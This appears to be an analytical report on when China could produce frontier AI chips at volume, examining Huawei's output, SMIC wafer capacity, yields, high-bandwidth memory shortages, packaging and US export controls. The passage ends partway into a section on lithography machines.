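# When China could mass-produce frontier AI chips, and how long the US lead in computing power lasts

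## What would count as China producing frontier AI chips at volume?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. A company's or country's AI compute is the number of these chips it has multiplied by the performance of each. American companies design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which is trying to build its own supply chain around Huawei, a telecommunications company that is now China's largest AI chip designer.

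Forecasters disagree about when that supply chain will produce significant quantities of frontier AI chips, meaning chips that perform at or near the level of the best then on sale. Some of the disagreement is about factories, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different things. One means a single Chinese chip as good as Nvidia's, another means enough chips for every Chinese buyer, and China could reach either goal years before the other.

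### From design to data centre

Designing a leading chip takes a year or more. Engineers decide what the chip must do, model its logic, and use specialised software to turn the model into a physical blueprint, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They draw the blueprint for one process node, a generation of chipmaking such as 7nm or 5nm, where smaller numbers mean denser, more efficient circuits. A designer that loses access to its factory therefore has to rework its designs too. Nvidia, in California, is the leading designer. Its chips provided over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips.

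Nvidia sends its chip design to TSMC, which prints it on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across. TSMC coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etches away the material left exposed. Building the transistors and then the metal wiring between them takes hundreds of steps, many of them repeats of this cycle. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China cannot buy them. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It prints a dense layer in several overlapping exposures, which is slower and costs more.

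A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, the individual chips. The yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects land at random with a density of D per square millimetre, a die of area A has a probability of about e^(−DA) of having none. In a report on Huawei updated in September 2026, Epoch AI gives the example of a process that yields 70% on a 137 mm² phone chip and would yield 12% on an 800 mm² AI die. Since the larger die also takes up more of the wafer, the same factory would get about thirty working phone chips for each working AI die. A Chinese phone with an advanced processor is therefore weak evidence that China can make AI chips at volume.

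The logic die, which does the arithmetic, needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory dies placed beside the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's supply, while the leading Chinese maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. In the packaging step, TSMC mounts logic and memory together on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. A package of Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. The finished packages go into servers and racks, with 72 to a rack in Nvidia's main product, and each package needs about a kilowatt of power.

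Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. For example, extra logic dies from SMIC can become AI chips only if there is enough memory to go with them. The table, which draws on the same two Epoch AI reports, compares the leaders at each step with their Chinese counterparts.

| Step | Leaders outside China | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei, Cambricon |
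| Logic fabrication | TSMC | SMIC |
| EUV machines | ASML | None in commercial production |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

### A lead that five countries share

The phrase "US monopoly" is shorthand for a supply chain that several countries share. The United States supplies the designs, part of the memory, and many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, from companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Taiwan fabricates most of the chips, although TSMC is building factories in Arizona. The Netherlands supplies the lithography machines, including the EUV machines that no American company makes. South Korea produces most of the memory, and Japan has other toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron and DISCO.

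The US claims jurisdiction over some foreign goods that depend on American technology, under foreign direct product rules. It still relies on its partners, though, and their controls don't fully match its own. Epoch AI finds that controls on machines for etching vertical channels through silicon, a step in stacking chips, cover Lam Research's machines but not Tokyo Electron's. Partner companies also don't always know who their customers are. TSMC made dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the number at roughly 3 million, while Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put it at over 2 million. A Chinese brand on a chip therefore does not yet prove that the chip was made in China. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found TSMC logic and Korean memory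 inside it.

The United States imposed the controls in stages, starting with a move in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, announced much wider rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). These required licences for advanced AI chips and for tools bound for Chinese factories above set levels of sophistication (for logic, 16 or 14nm and below), with a presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned factories. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, variants that fell just within the limits. Both were banned in October 2023, according to Epoch AI. A further package on 2 December 2024 added HBM. By the law firm Thompson Hine's count, it also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and put 140 more organisations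 on a restricted list. Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions from the new tool rules. In exchange, Washington expected them to announce related controls of their own, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

### Turning chips into compute

Chip counts are misleading when the chips differ in computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but expects those chips to provide less than 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. To add different chips together, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the flagship chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips.

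Blablová and Rahman list specifications for three chips, which we can use for a worked example. They give speeds for 16-bit arithmetic in teraFLOP/s, or trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 752 ÷ 989 = 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 2,250 ÷ 989 = 2.28 | 8.0 |

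An Nvidia B200 has about three times the computing power of a Huawei 910C. A cluster of 100,000 B200s has about as much computing power as 228,000 H100s, and Huawei would need about 300,000 910Cs to match it, the same number RAND estimates.

Using 16 bits instead of 8 does no harm here, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, which leaves the ratios between chips unchanged. Nvidia's B300 is an exception at 4 bits. It runs at 2,500 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 13,500 with 4-bit numbers, which is 5.4 times as fast instead of the expected four. Epoch AI reports that the B300 has almost seven times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, but that is a 4-bit comparison, so its difference from the threefold gap in the table only partly reflects a Chinese decline. On the 8-bit measure, an Ascend 950 is equivalent to only about half an H100,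 less than the older 910C. Huawei gave it smaller logic dies, probably to get a tolerable yield from SMIC now that TSMC's dies are running out.

An H100-equivalent is a theoretical figure that omits several factors affecting how fast a chip works in practice, including memory bandwidth. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute die, so both count as the same number of H100-equivalents, but the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT has 4. The difference hardly matters while a model processes a prompt, which is mostly arithmetic, but it matters a great deal while the model generates its answer, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory.

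Links between chips also matter, because large models run on many chips at once and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. Each 910C in Huawei's CloudMatrix system can send 0.4 terabytes a second to the others, compared with 0.9 for a Blackwell chip in Nvidia's rack. Huawei compensates by joining 384 chips where Nvidia joins 72, but larger systems draw more power and break down more often.

Software also matters. Nvidia's CUDA, the tools programmers use to run code on its chips, had a head start of about a decade on Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers often describe as unstable and badly documented. Blablová and Rahman report tests by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in which Huawei's 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% based on the chips' rated speeds. They take this to mean 60% of the H100's rated speed, or 593 teraFLOP/s. But if DeepSeek was comparing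 the 910C with the 700 to 750 teraFLOP/s that H100s reach in practice, the Huawei chip managed only 420 to 450.

The simple count is a poor measure of growth in the capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The count works better for comparing the United States with China. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's in compute and 3.2% in memory bandwidth. Measuring by bandwidth roughly triples Huawei's share, but the share is still very small, and accounting for Huawei's weaker software would lower it.

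### Four thresholds

Forecasts about Chinese chips conflate four different achievements: making a chip that matches a current American one, making enough chips to meet domestic demand, making a surplus for export, and matching the United States in total yearly output. China may not reach them in that order.

A Chinese chip that matches an American one is the easiest milestone to announce, and on paper China has already reached it once. In 2022 the Chinese company Biren presented the BR100, with a rated 16-bit speed of 1,024 teraFLOP/s against the H100's 989. But export restrictions cut off the wafers Biren needed from TSMC, and the BR100 never reached volume production. American chips have since improved, and Epoch AI expects the first Huawei chip to come close to the B200 to be the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four years after the B200. A claim that China will match an American chip is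 of little use unless it specifies the American chip, the date, and the factory that will make the Chinese one.

Meeting domestic demand is a matter of quantity, and China could do it with inferior chips if it had enough wafers, memory and electricity. The quantity needed is hard to forecast because demand grows with the use of AI and depends on whether Chinese companies may buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. But this happened during a pause in Nvidia's official exports, and it does not show that Huawei can meet demand. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects even Huawei's peak production to fall well short of what Chinese buyers want.

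A surplus for export would matter most to governments that might buy Chinese chips instead of American ones, such as those of the Gulf states. A surplus would presumably come only after domestic demand was met, but Beijing could export chips while its own labs went short, so a few foreign sales would not show that a surplus existed. RAND argues that China's shortage of compute limits both its chip exports and the AI services it can offer to foreigners. Customers also run a legal risk, because American rules, as Blablová and Rahman interpreted them in July 2025, effectively blacklisted the use of Chinese AI hardware anywhere in the world.

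Two thresholds matter most for decisions about who receives American chips. Both concern the window in which the United States and its allies can supply frontier compute in quantity and China cannot. For a Chinese buyer, the window starts to close as China's output catches up with its own demand, but for a buyer in the Gulf, it stays open until China has chips to spare. China could reach both thresholds without parity, and making small batches of a chip that matches American ones would not be enough to reach either. "Production at volume" should therefore mean output at least on the scale of China's own demand.

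Parity is the most demanding of the four. It means a compute share of 100%, where compute share is China's output of AI compute in a year divided by US-designed output in the same year. Epoch AI's figure of less than 4% for 2026 compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, leaving out other American designers. Broadcom, which handles physical design and manufacturing orders for Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's expected total for the whole year is 880,000. Including other Chinese designers would raise China's total somewhat. The compute in newly sold AI chips has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If US-designed output grew at that rate and China doubled its output every year, China's share would shrink by a fifth annually.

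The share of AI chips China owns also differs from the share it produces, because it has imported and smuggled chips as well as making them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, as of October 2026, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

Some analysts doubt that national totals are the right measure. Barath Harithas, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues in its paper *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China needs only to gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up with the Americans. He says China could already match the largest US training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. RAND accepts that China can train competitive models but holds that total compute decides how many laboratories a country can support and how widely it can put AI to work.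 The two positions are compatible, because Harithas is concerned with training a single model and RAND with using many. But on his own numbers, Harithas's argument holds only for a limited time. He counts on chips that China had mostly bought from Nvidia, and he expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. At that scale, China would need to make more chips as well as gather them in one place.

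## How many AI chips does China make now, and what limits the number?

Huawei probably shipped between 500,000 and 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and is on course for about a million in 2026. Other Chinese designers together may be selling at least as many. These figures are all outside estimates, and the highest estimate for 2025 is four times the lowest.

The most detailed estimate is in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counts logic dies, memory and finished chips separately. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives the company's reported production target for 2026. *AI and the American Dream* (2026), Senate Banking Committee testimony by David Feith of the Hudson Institute, compares Huawei's output with America's. The newest counts, by the market research firms IDC and TrendForce,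 appear in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (November 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

| Period | Source and date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 507,000 | Huawei Ascends shipped, mostly 910Bs |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department, 2025 | 200,000 | Huawei Ascends |
| 2025 | Press reports, 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | Huawei Ascends |
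| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends shipped, including those with TSMC dies |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Almost 1.5 million | Ascends for which SMIC would make dies, finished or not |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 910Cs that CXMT's memory could support |
| 2026 | Tom's Hardware, mid-2026 | About 750,000 | Huawei's target for the Ascend 950PR alone |
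| 2026 | Feith, June 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | Huawei's output, against 6.89 million for the United States |
| January to June 2026 | IDC, in Global Times, November 2026 | 572,000 | Huawei accelerators shipped in China |
| 2026 | TrendForce, in Global Times, November 2026 | 5 million | High-end AI chips shipped in China, probably including foreign ones |

### Reconciling the counts

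Huawei's revenue supports the higher estimates for 2025. Tom's Hardware puts the company's AI processor sales that year at $7.5 billion, which would be $37,500 per chip if it had sold only 200,000. But a board with a 910C cost about 90,000 yuan, or some $13,500, at the start of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). At that price, $7.5 billion would cover about 560,000 chips, and more if many were the older 910B. The revenue may include some servers and networking equipment, which would lower the number, but hardly to 200,000.

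Huawei's own statements also suggest that the Commerce figure of 200,000 chips for 2025 is too low. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei claimed at its annual conference in September 2026 to have deployed over 1,000 "super-nodes" built from 910Cs. If each has 384 chips, like the CloudMatrix system, the super-nodes contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Huawei installed them over more than a year, so the claim alone doesn't refute the 2025 figure, but it also excludes 910Cs in ordinary servers. Patel and colleagues call the Commerce figure "significantly off the mark". It would be more defensible as an estimate of how many chips Huawei could have made without TSMC's dies.

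SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 was too low. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall to perhaps 300,000 910Cs once it used up its foreign memory. By IDC's count, Huawei had shipped almost twice that many chips by the end of June. However, the forecast assumed no smuggling and was for the 910C, which has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950PR, now Huawei's best-selling chip. Some of the chips shipped in early 2026 may also have come from stock.

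A second check, based on revenue, gives a similar total. Huawei expects $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The price of a 950PR rose during the year from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 ($9,000 to $12,000), so 750,000 of them would bring in between $6.8 billion and $9 billion. At the prices in The Standard's report, the remaining $3 billion to $5 billion would buy about 180,000 to 390,000 of the 910C. The total is then 0.9 to 1.1 million chips, in line with twice IDC's half-year count. Sales of the much more expensive 950DT, which Huawei promised for the last quarter, would reduce the total a little.

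IDC also counted 678,000 Nvidia chips, 34% of the Chinese market. If IDC measures market share by number of chips, all suppliers together would have shipped about 2 million in six months. That would leave about 740,000 from suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei, presumably mostly Chinese designers such as Cambricon. At 2 million every six months, the whole market would reach 4 million in a year, so TrendForce's forecast of 5 million almost certainly includes foreign chips as well as Chinese ones.

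These figures are uncertain, because IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips seems inconsistent with other reports of Nvidia's sales in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the first half of 2026 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, and ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report on Huawei's sales, adds that Nvidia's first small shipments of the H200 to China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. IDC may be including weaker cards, or chips that reached China unofficially. If it counted Huawei's chips as broadly, some of the 572,000 are much weaker than a 910C.

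Feith's figures look too low for both countries. They come from an Institute for Progress report of October 2025, and the 6.89 million covers all American production, most of which is Nvidia's. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so Feith's range for Huawei is 157,000 to 404,000 H100-equivalents for the year. The chips in IDC's half-year count would equal 286,000 H100-equivalents if all were 950s and 435,000 if all were 910Cs. Epoch AI's newer estimate for the whole of 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is more than double Feith's upper figure. But Epoch AI also puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, which implies that Nvidia alone will produce at least 8.7 million B300-equivalents. Huawei's output is therefore still a low single-digit percentage of American output, not far above the 1% to 2% that Feith gave the senators.

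### The three million dies from TSMC

Huawei's total is also a poor measure of SMIC's output, because so many of the dies came from Taiwan. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei's proxy. RAND estimates their combined computing power at about a million H100s. This is consistent with the chips' specifications. At two dies each, 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million 910Cs, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s.

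The TSMC dies could account for every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two. The 2025 shipments of 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs needed 1.46 million dies, according to Patel and colleagues' figures. The 2024 shipments, mostly 910Bs, needed between 0.5 and 0.76 million. The two years together needed at most 2.2 million, so Huawei could have lost almost a quarter of the TSMC dies in packaging and still had enough. SMIC did make some of the dies in those chips, but the shipment totals alone can't show how many.

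Patel and colleagues give a much higher estimate of SMIC's output. They expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies in total, and thought many of these would go unused for lack of memory. This is hard to reconcile with their other claims that Huawei would have finished only 1,175,000 chips that year with unlimited memory, and far fewer without the TSMC dies. If SMIC had made 2.5 million good dies that year, Huawei would have had little need for TSMC's.

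The Ascend 950PR is a better test, since SMIC makes it on its newest process, N+3. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, so Huawei's shipments from the second half of the year should be better evidence about SMIC than those of the previous two years. That evidence will come late, however, because JPMorgan, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three for TSMC on similar nodes. Nearly every Ascend that Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore began as a wafer before May.

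TSMC may still be helping in other ways. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei uses shell companies to get TSMC to make its server processors and the switches that connect the chips in CloudMatrix. Every wafer TSMC makes for those products frees one at SMIC for Ascend chips. In June 2026, Feith warned that a gap in American rules might let Chinese companies order advanced chips openly from TSMC or Samsung.

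### Wafers

The first limit on those factories is the number of wafers they can process at 7nm or better. Current estimates differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the figure for the whole country at less than 20,000, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026).

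The lower figure is more plausible. Tom's Hardware reports that China's capacity at 22nm and below was between 30,000 and 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. If SMIC alone had 45,000 at 7nm, that would leave at most 5,000 for 14nm and 22nm chips, which China also makes. The two estimates may also measure different things, since a factory can have machines capable of 7nm work and use them for something else.

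According to Nikkei's sources, China wants to reach 100,000 wafers in one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. Reuters' summary gives no unit of time, but the figures must be monthly. Tom's Hardware reports the targets per month, and 20,000 wafers a year would make only about 320,000 two-die AI chips on the assumptions worked through below, with no wafers left for Huawei's phones. For 2030, Tom's Hardware has total output reaching 500,000 wafers a month, while Reuters has China adding 500,000, which would bring the total to about 600,000. Reuters' version is more reliable because it was summarising Nikkei directly.

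The first target is ambitious but not out of line with other forecasts, since Patel and colleagues expected 80,000 from SMIC alone in 2027. The second would require China to multiply its capacity by about 30 in under five years. CXMT runs about 300,000 wafers a month across all its factories, and those are for memory chips, which are less demanding to make. Nikkei's sources were describing intentions, and Chinese factories may not be able to get enough machines to meet either target.

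Some of the new capacity will belong to Huawei. Patel and colleagues say the company and its network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost nothing two years earlier. They cite reports that its factories could outproduce SMIC by 2026. Tom's Hardware more cautiously reports two dedicated plants with unclear ownership, which could exceed SMIC's comparable lines once they are fully running. Feith mentions dozens of factories that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei. None of these accounts gives a wafer count, so Huawei's own factories are the largest unknown in any estimate of Chinese capacity.

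Reports also differ on how advanced the newest wafers are. Tom's Hardware calls N+3 a 7nm-class process, while Nikkei's sources described chips at the "5-nm performance level". The two descriptions are compatible, because node names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip, and a well-designed chip made on a 7nm-class process can approach the speed of an early 5nm one. Output depends on density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, because a denser process gets more computing power out of each wafer. Tom's Hardware gives no density for N+3. Based on that report, "7nm-class" is the safer label, and the choice doesn't affect the wafer counts, because both outlets count 7nm and 5nm wafers together.

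In July 2026 the trade newspaper DIGITIMES counted 15 Chinese designers competing for SMIC's 7nm-class lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called this competition a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than design skill. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reported that SMIC's factories were close to full in the third quarter. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, described a prevailing view in the industry that a severe capacity shortage will begin in 2027 and last until at least the middle of 2028.

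Part of the competition for SMIC's advanced capacity is between AI chips and phone processors. Patel and colleagues explain that SMIC gave only a small share of this capacity to Ascends because phone processors, which are small and yield better, made more money. They argue that this could change quickly. TSMC can still make processors for other Chinese phone brands, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, so Huawei could cut back its own phone chips without causing a phone shortage in China. But Huawei would give up profitable sales, and Cambricon and the other designers would want a share of the freed wafers.

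Customers are already splitting their orders among these designers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, gets its domestic chips mainly from Huawei, Cambricon and the much smaller Iluvatar CoreX, in that order. A source told The Standard that Iluvatar had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, partly by giving up chips it had reserved for its own use.

### Yield

A wafer holds fewer whole AI chips, or dies, than its area suggests, because some dies at the edge are incomplete. The usual approximation for the number of whole dies of area A on a wafer of diameter d is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where the second term subtracts the incomplete dies. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², or about 65 of 800 mm².

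As an illustration with round numbers, suppose SMIC devotes 10,000 wafers a month to a chip like the 910C, which has two large dies, and gets 80 dies from each wafer. If 40% of the dies work, each wafer yields 32 good ones, enough for 16 chips. In a year, 120,000 wafers would make 1.92 million chips.

The 40% yield is the weakest of these assumptions. In Epoch AI's example from the previous section, a process yields 70% on a 137 mm² phone chip, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, a 665 mm² die would yield only 18%. To reach 40%, SMIC would have to cut the defect rate roughly in half, or switch off the damaged parts of some faulty dies and sell those dies as slower chips.

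| Illustration: 10,000 wafers a month | 40% yield | 18% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer, out of 80 | 32 | 14 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 16 | 7 |
| Chips per year | 1.92 million | 0.84 million |
| Memory stacks needed, at eight per chip | 15.4 million | 6.7 million |

This range of yields helps explain why analysts disagree about whether wafers are scarce. Making a million two-die chips a year would take about 5,200 wafers a month at the higher yield and 11,900 at the lower. The national total is less than 20,000 a month, so the higher yield would leave plenty of wafers for phones and for Huawei's rivals, while the lower would use more than half the supply.

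Patel and colleagues write in the SemiAnalysis report that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". This is a slip, because at 80 dies to a wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million, including the ones that don't work. The claim is reasonable if they meant millions a year, since 20,000 wafers a month at 40% yield would give 7.7 million working dies a year. They also estimate that, with enough memory, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. By the same arithmetic, that would take about 26,000 wafers a month, more than Nikkei's sources thought the whole country had.

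### Memory

These chips all need high-bandwidth memory, for which China has so far depended on a stockpile. Patel and colleagues estimate that it had obtained 13 million stacks by September 2025, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The US gave companies four weeks, until the end of December 2024, to comply with its new memory controls, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in that time. Chinese buyers later obtained some more by acquiring non-functional chips for the memory inside them. SemiAnalysis estimates that the 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. That is about eight stacks per chip, the same number used in the illustration.

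Analysts disagreed about how long the stockpile would last. RAND wrote in spring 2025 that China had enough for the next few years, while Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of 2025. By the Patel team's own numbers, it seems to have lasted somewhat longer. Huawei shipped 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025, which would have used 10.5 million stacks even if every chip had carried eight. The remaining 2.5 million, minus whatever Cambricon and others took, could have supplied up to 300,000 910Cs in 2026.

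Beyond the stockpile, China can get memory stacks from its own production and the grey market. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 chips, about an eighth of the 1.92 million in the illustration. SMIC could make the logic dies for those chips with 1,300 wafers a month. If CXMT were the only source of stacks, expanding SMIC's output beyond that would not give China more AI chips of this kind.

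Even 2 million stacks now looks too high. As of November 2026, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT had sent several Chinese designers samples of HBM3E, the generation that makes up most HBM now on sale, and expected to begin limited production by the end of the year. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, from late October, reports a yield of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the samples performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. The figures come from two anonymous sources, but low yields are to be expected at this stage.

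HBM is difficult to make because one bad layer ruins the whole stack. For example, if each layer had a 90% chance of surviving the process, 43% of eight-layer stacks would work, and only 28% of twelve-layer stacks. Even the leading manufacturers struggle with tall stacks. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that some customers were asking for shorter stacks to get more of them from the same capacity.

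CXMT has enough ordinary memory wafers. Patel and colleagues calculated that it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its capacity. But it lacked the equipment to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, especially the tools for etching the vertical connections between layers and bonding the dies together. Patel and colleagues thought the conversion was inevitable but that well-aimed sanctions could slow it. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, that alone would give it two to three and a half times as many stacks from the same wafers.

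CXMT also has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly. A worldwide memory shortage has made its ordinary products extremely profitable, with a gross margin of almost 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026. Each wafer it diverts to HBM, at a yield of 20% to 30%, means fewer sales of memory it already makes well. The prospectus for its July share listing doesn't mention an HBM project. Beijing can push the company to make HBM anyway, and the decision to begin production at such low yields suggests pressure from either the government or chip designers desperate for supply.

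Huawei says it has two memory designs of its own, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, but hasn't disclosed who makes them. The Tom's Hardware article on Huawei's revenue describes them as a partnership with CXMT, while its article on the memory industry says their source is unnamed. If CXMT is not yet producing in volume, much of the memory in the several hundred thousand chips Huawei shipped in early 2026 must have come from the stockpile, the grey market, or an unidentified factory. One candidate is XMC in Wuhan. It has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but no one has confirmed any output.

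Prices are the best evidence of the shortage. The Standard reported in September that Chinese designers increasingly buy HBM on the grey market for several times the price elsewhere. Huawei raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, and Cambricon added 20% to 30% to the price of its next chip. Even the old 910C, whose design costs Huawei recovered long ago, rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 during the year. The Standard's sources specifically blamed memory for the increases, though strong demand would also raise prices.

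The orders are large compared with what CXMT can supply. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If a 950DT needs as many stacks as a 910C, DeepSeek's chips would need 1.3 million stacks, about two-thirds of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in all of 2026.

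AI chips that only run models can avoid HBM by using the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops, or memory bonded directly onto the processor, an approach the company PieceMakers is pursuing. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for training the leading language models with current methods or serving them to many users. Using it could still raise the number of Chinese AI chips considerably.

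Liang and Li emphasize wafers and SemiAnalysis emphasizes memory, and both may be right, for different companies. Huawei had a stock of TSMC dies until at least early 2026 and is SMIC's most important AI customer, so it is more likely to run short of memory than of wafers. A small designer that uses ordinary memory has to wait for wafers. Now that the TSMC dies are running out, Huawei could face both shortages at once. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said the company cannot meet demand even within China, according to ServerNews, though he didn't say which component was limiting supply.

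### Packaging

Packaging, the last step, is the least well documented. Each 910C combines two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and if the assembly fails, the packaging plant can lose all ten. In the illustration, a packaging yield of 90% would reduce 1.92 million chips to 1.73 million and waste 1.5 million memory stacks, three-quarters of what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in a year. A packaging defect therefore does much more harm in China than in Taiwan, where TSMC's customers can buy more memory.

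Patel and colleagues assume that Chinese companies have lower packaging yields than industry leaders TSMC, ASE and Amkor, but don't suggest that packaging currently limits Huawei's output. The Chinese packaging specialists JCET and Tongfu are building capacity for both final assembly and memory stacking. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their memory in-house, whereas CXMT can outsource this step. Dividing the work lets several companies expand at once, and means that sanctions against CXMT alone would miss part of the process.

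The only public capacity figure is for a memory packaging plant that CXMT is building in Shanghai for at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion). Tom's Hardware reports that it should be ready by the end of 2026 and will handle about 30,000 "units" a month. These units are more likely to be wafers, each of which carries many memory dies, than finished stacks. A plant that made only 360,000 stacks a year, enough for 45,000 910Cs, would be a very poor return on the investment. If the units are wafers, the plant could process about a tenth of CXMT's current wafer output, and the number of working stacks it makes would depend mainly on how far CXMT can raise the yield from 20% or 30%.

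## When could China replace the chipmaking machines it cannot buy?

SMIC's low yields come partly from its lithography machines, which print patterns on wafers. China will probably be mass-producing 7nm chips with its own DUV machines by the early to mid-2030s, and using its own EUV machines in factories by the late 2030s. It may make a few working chips on a prototype EUV machine around 2030. China is furthest behind in lithography, but Chinese companies already make many of the other machines in a chip factory.

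### One exposure or several

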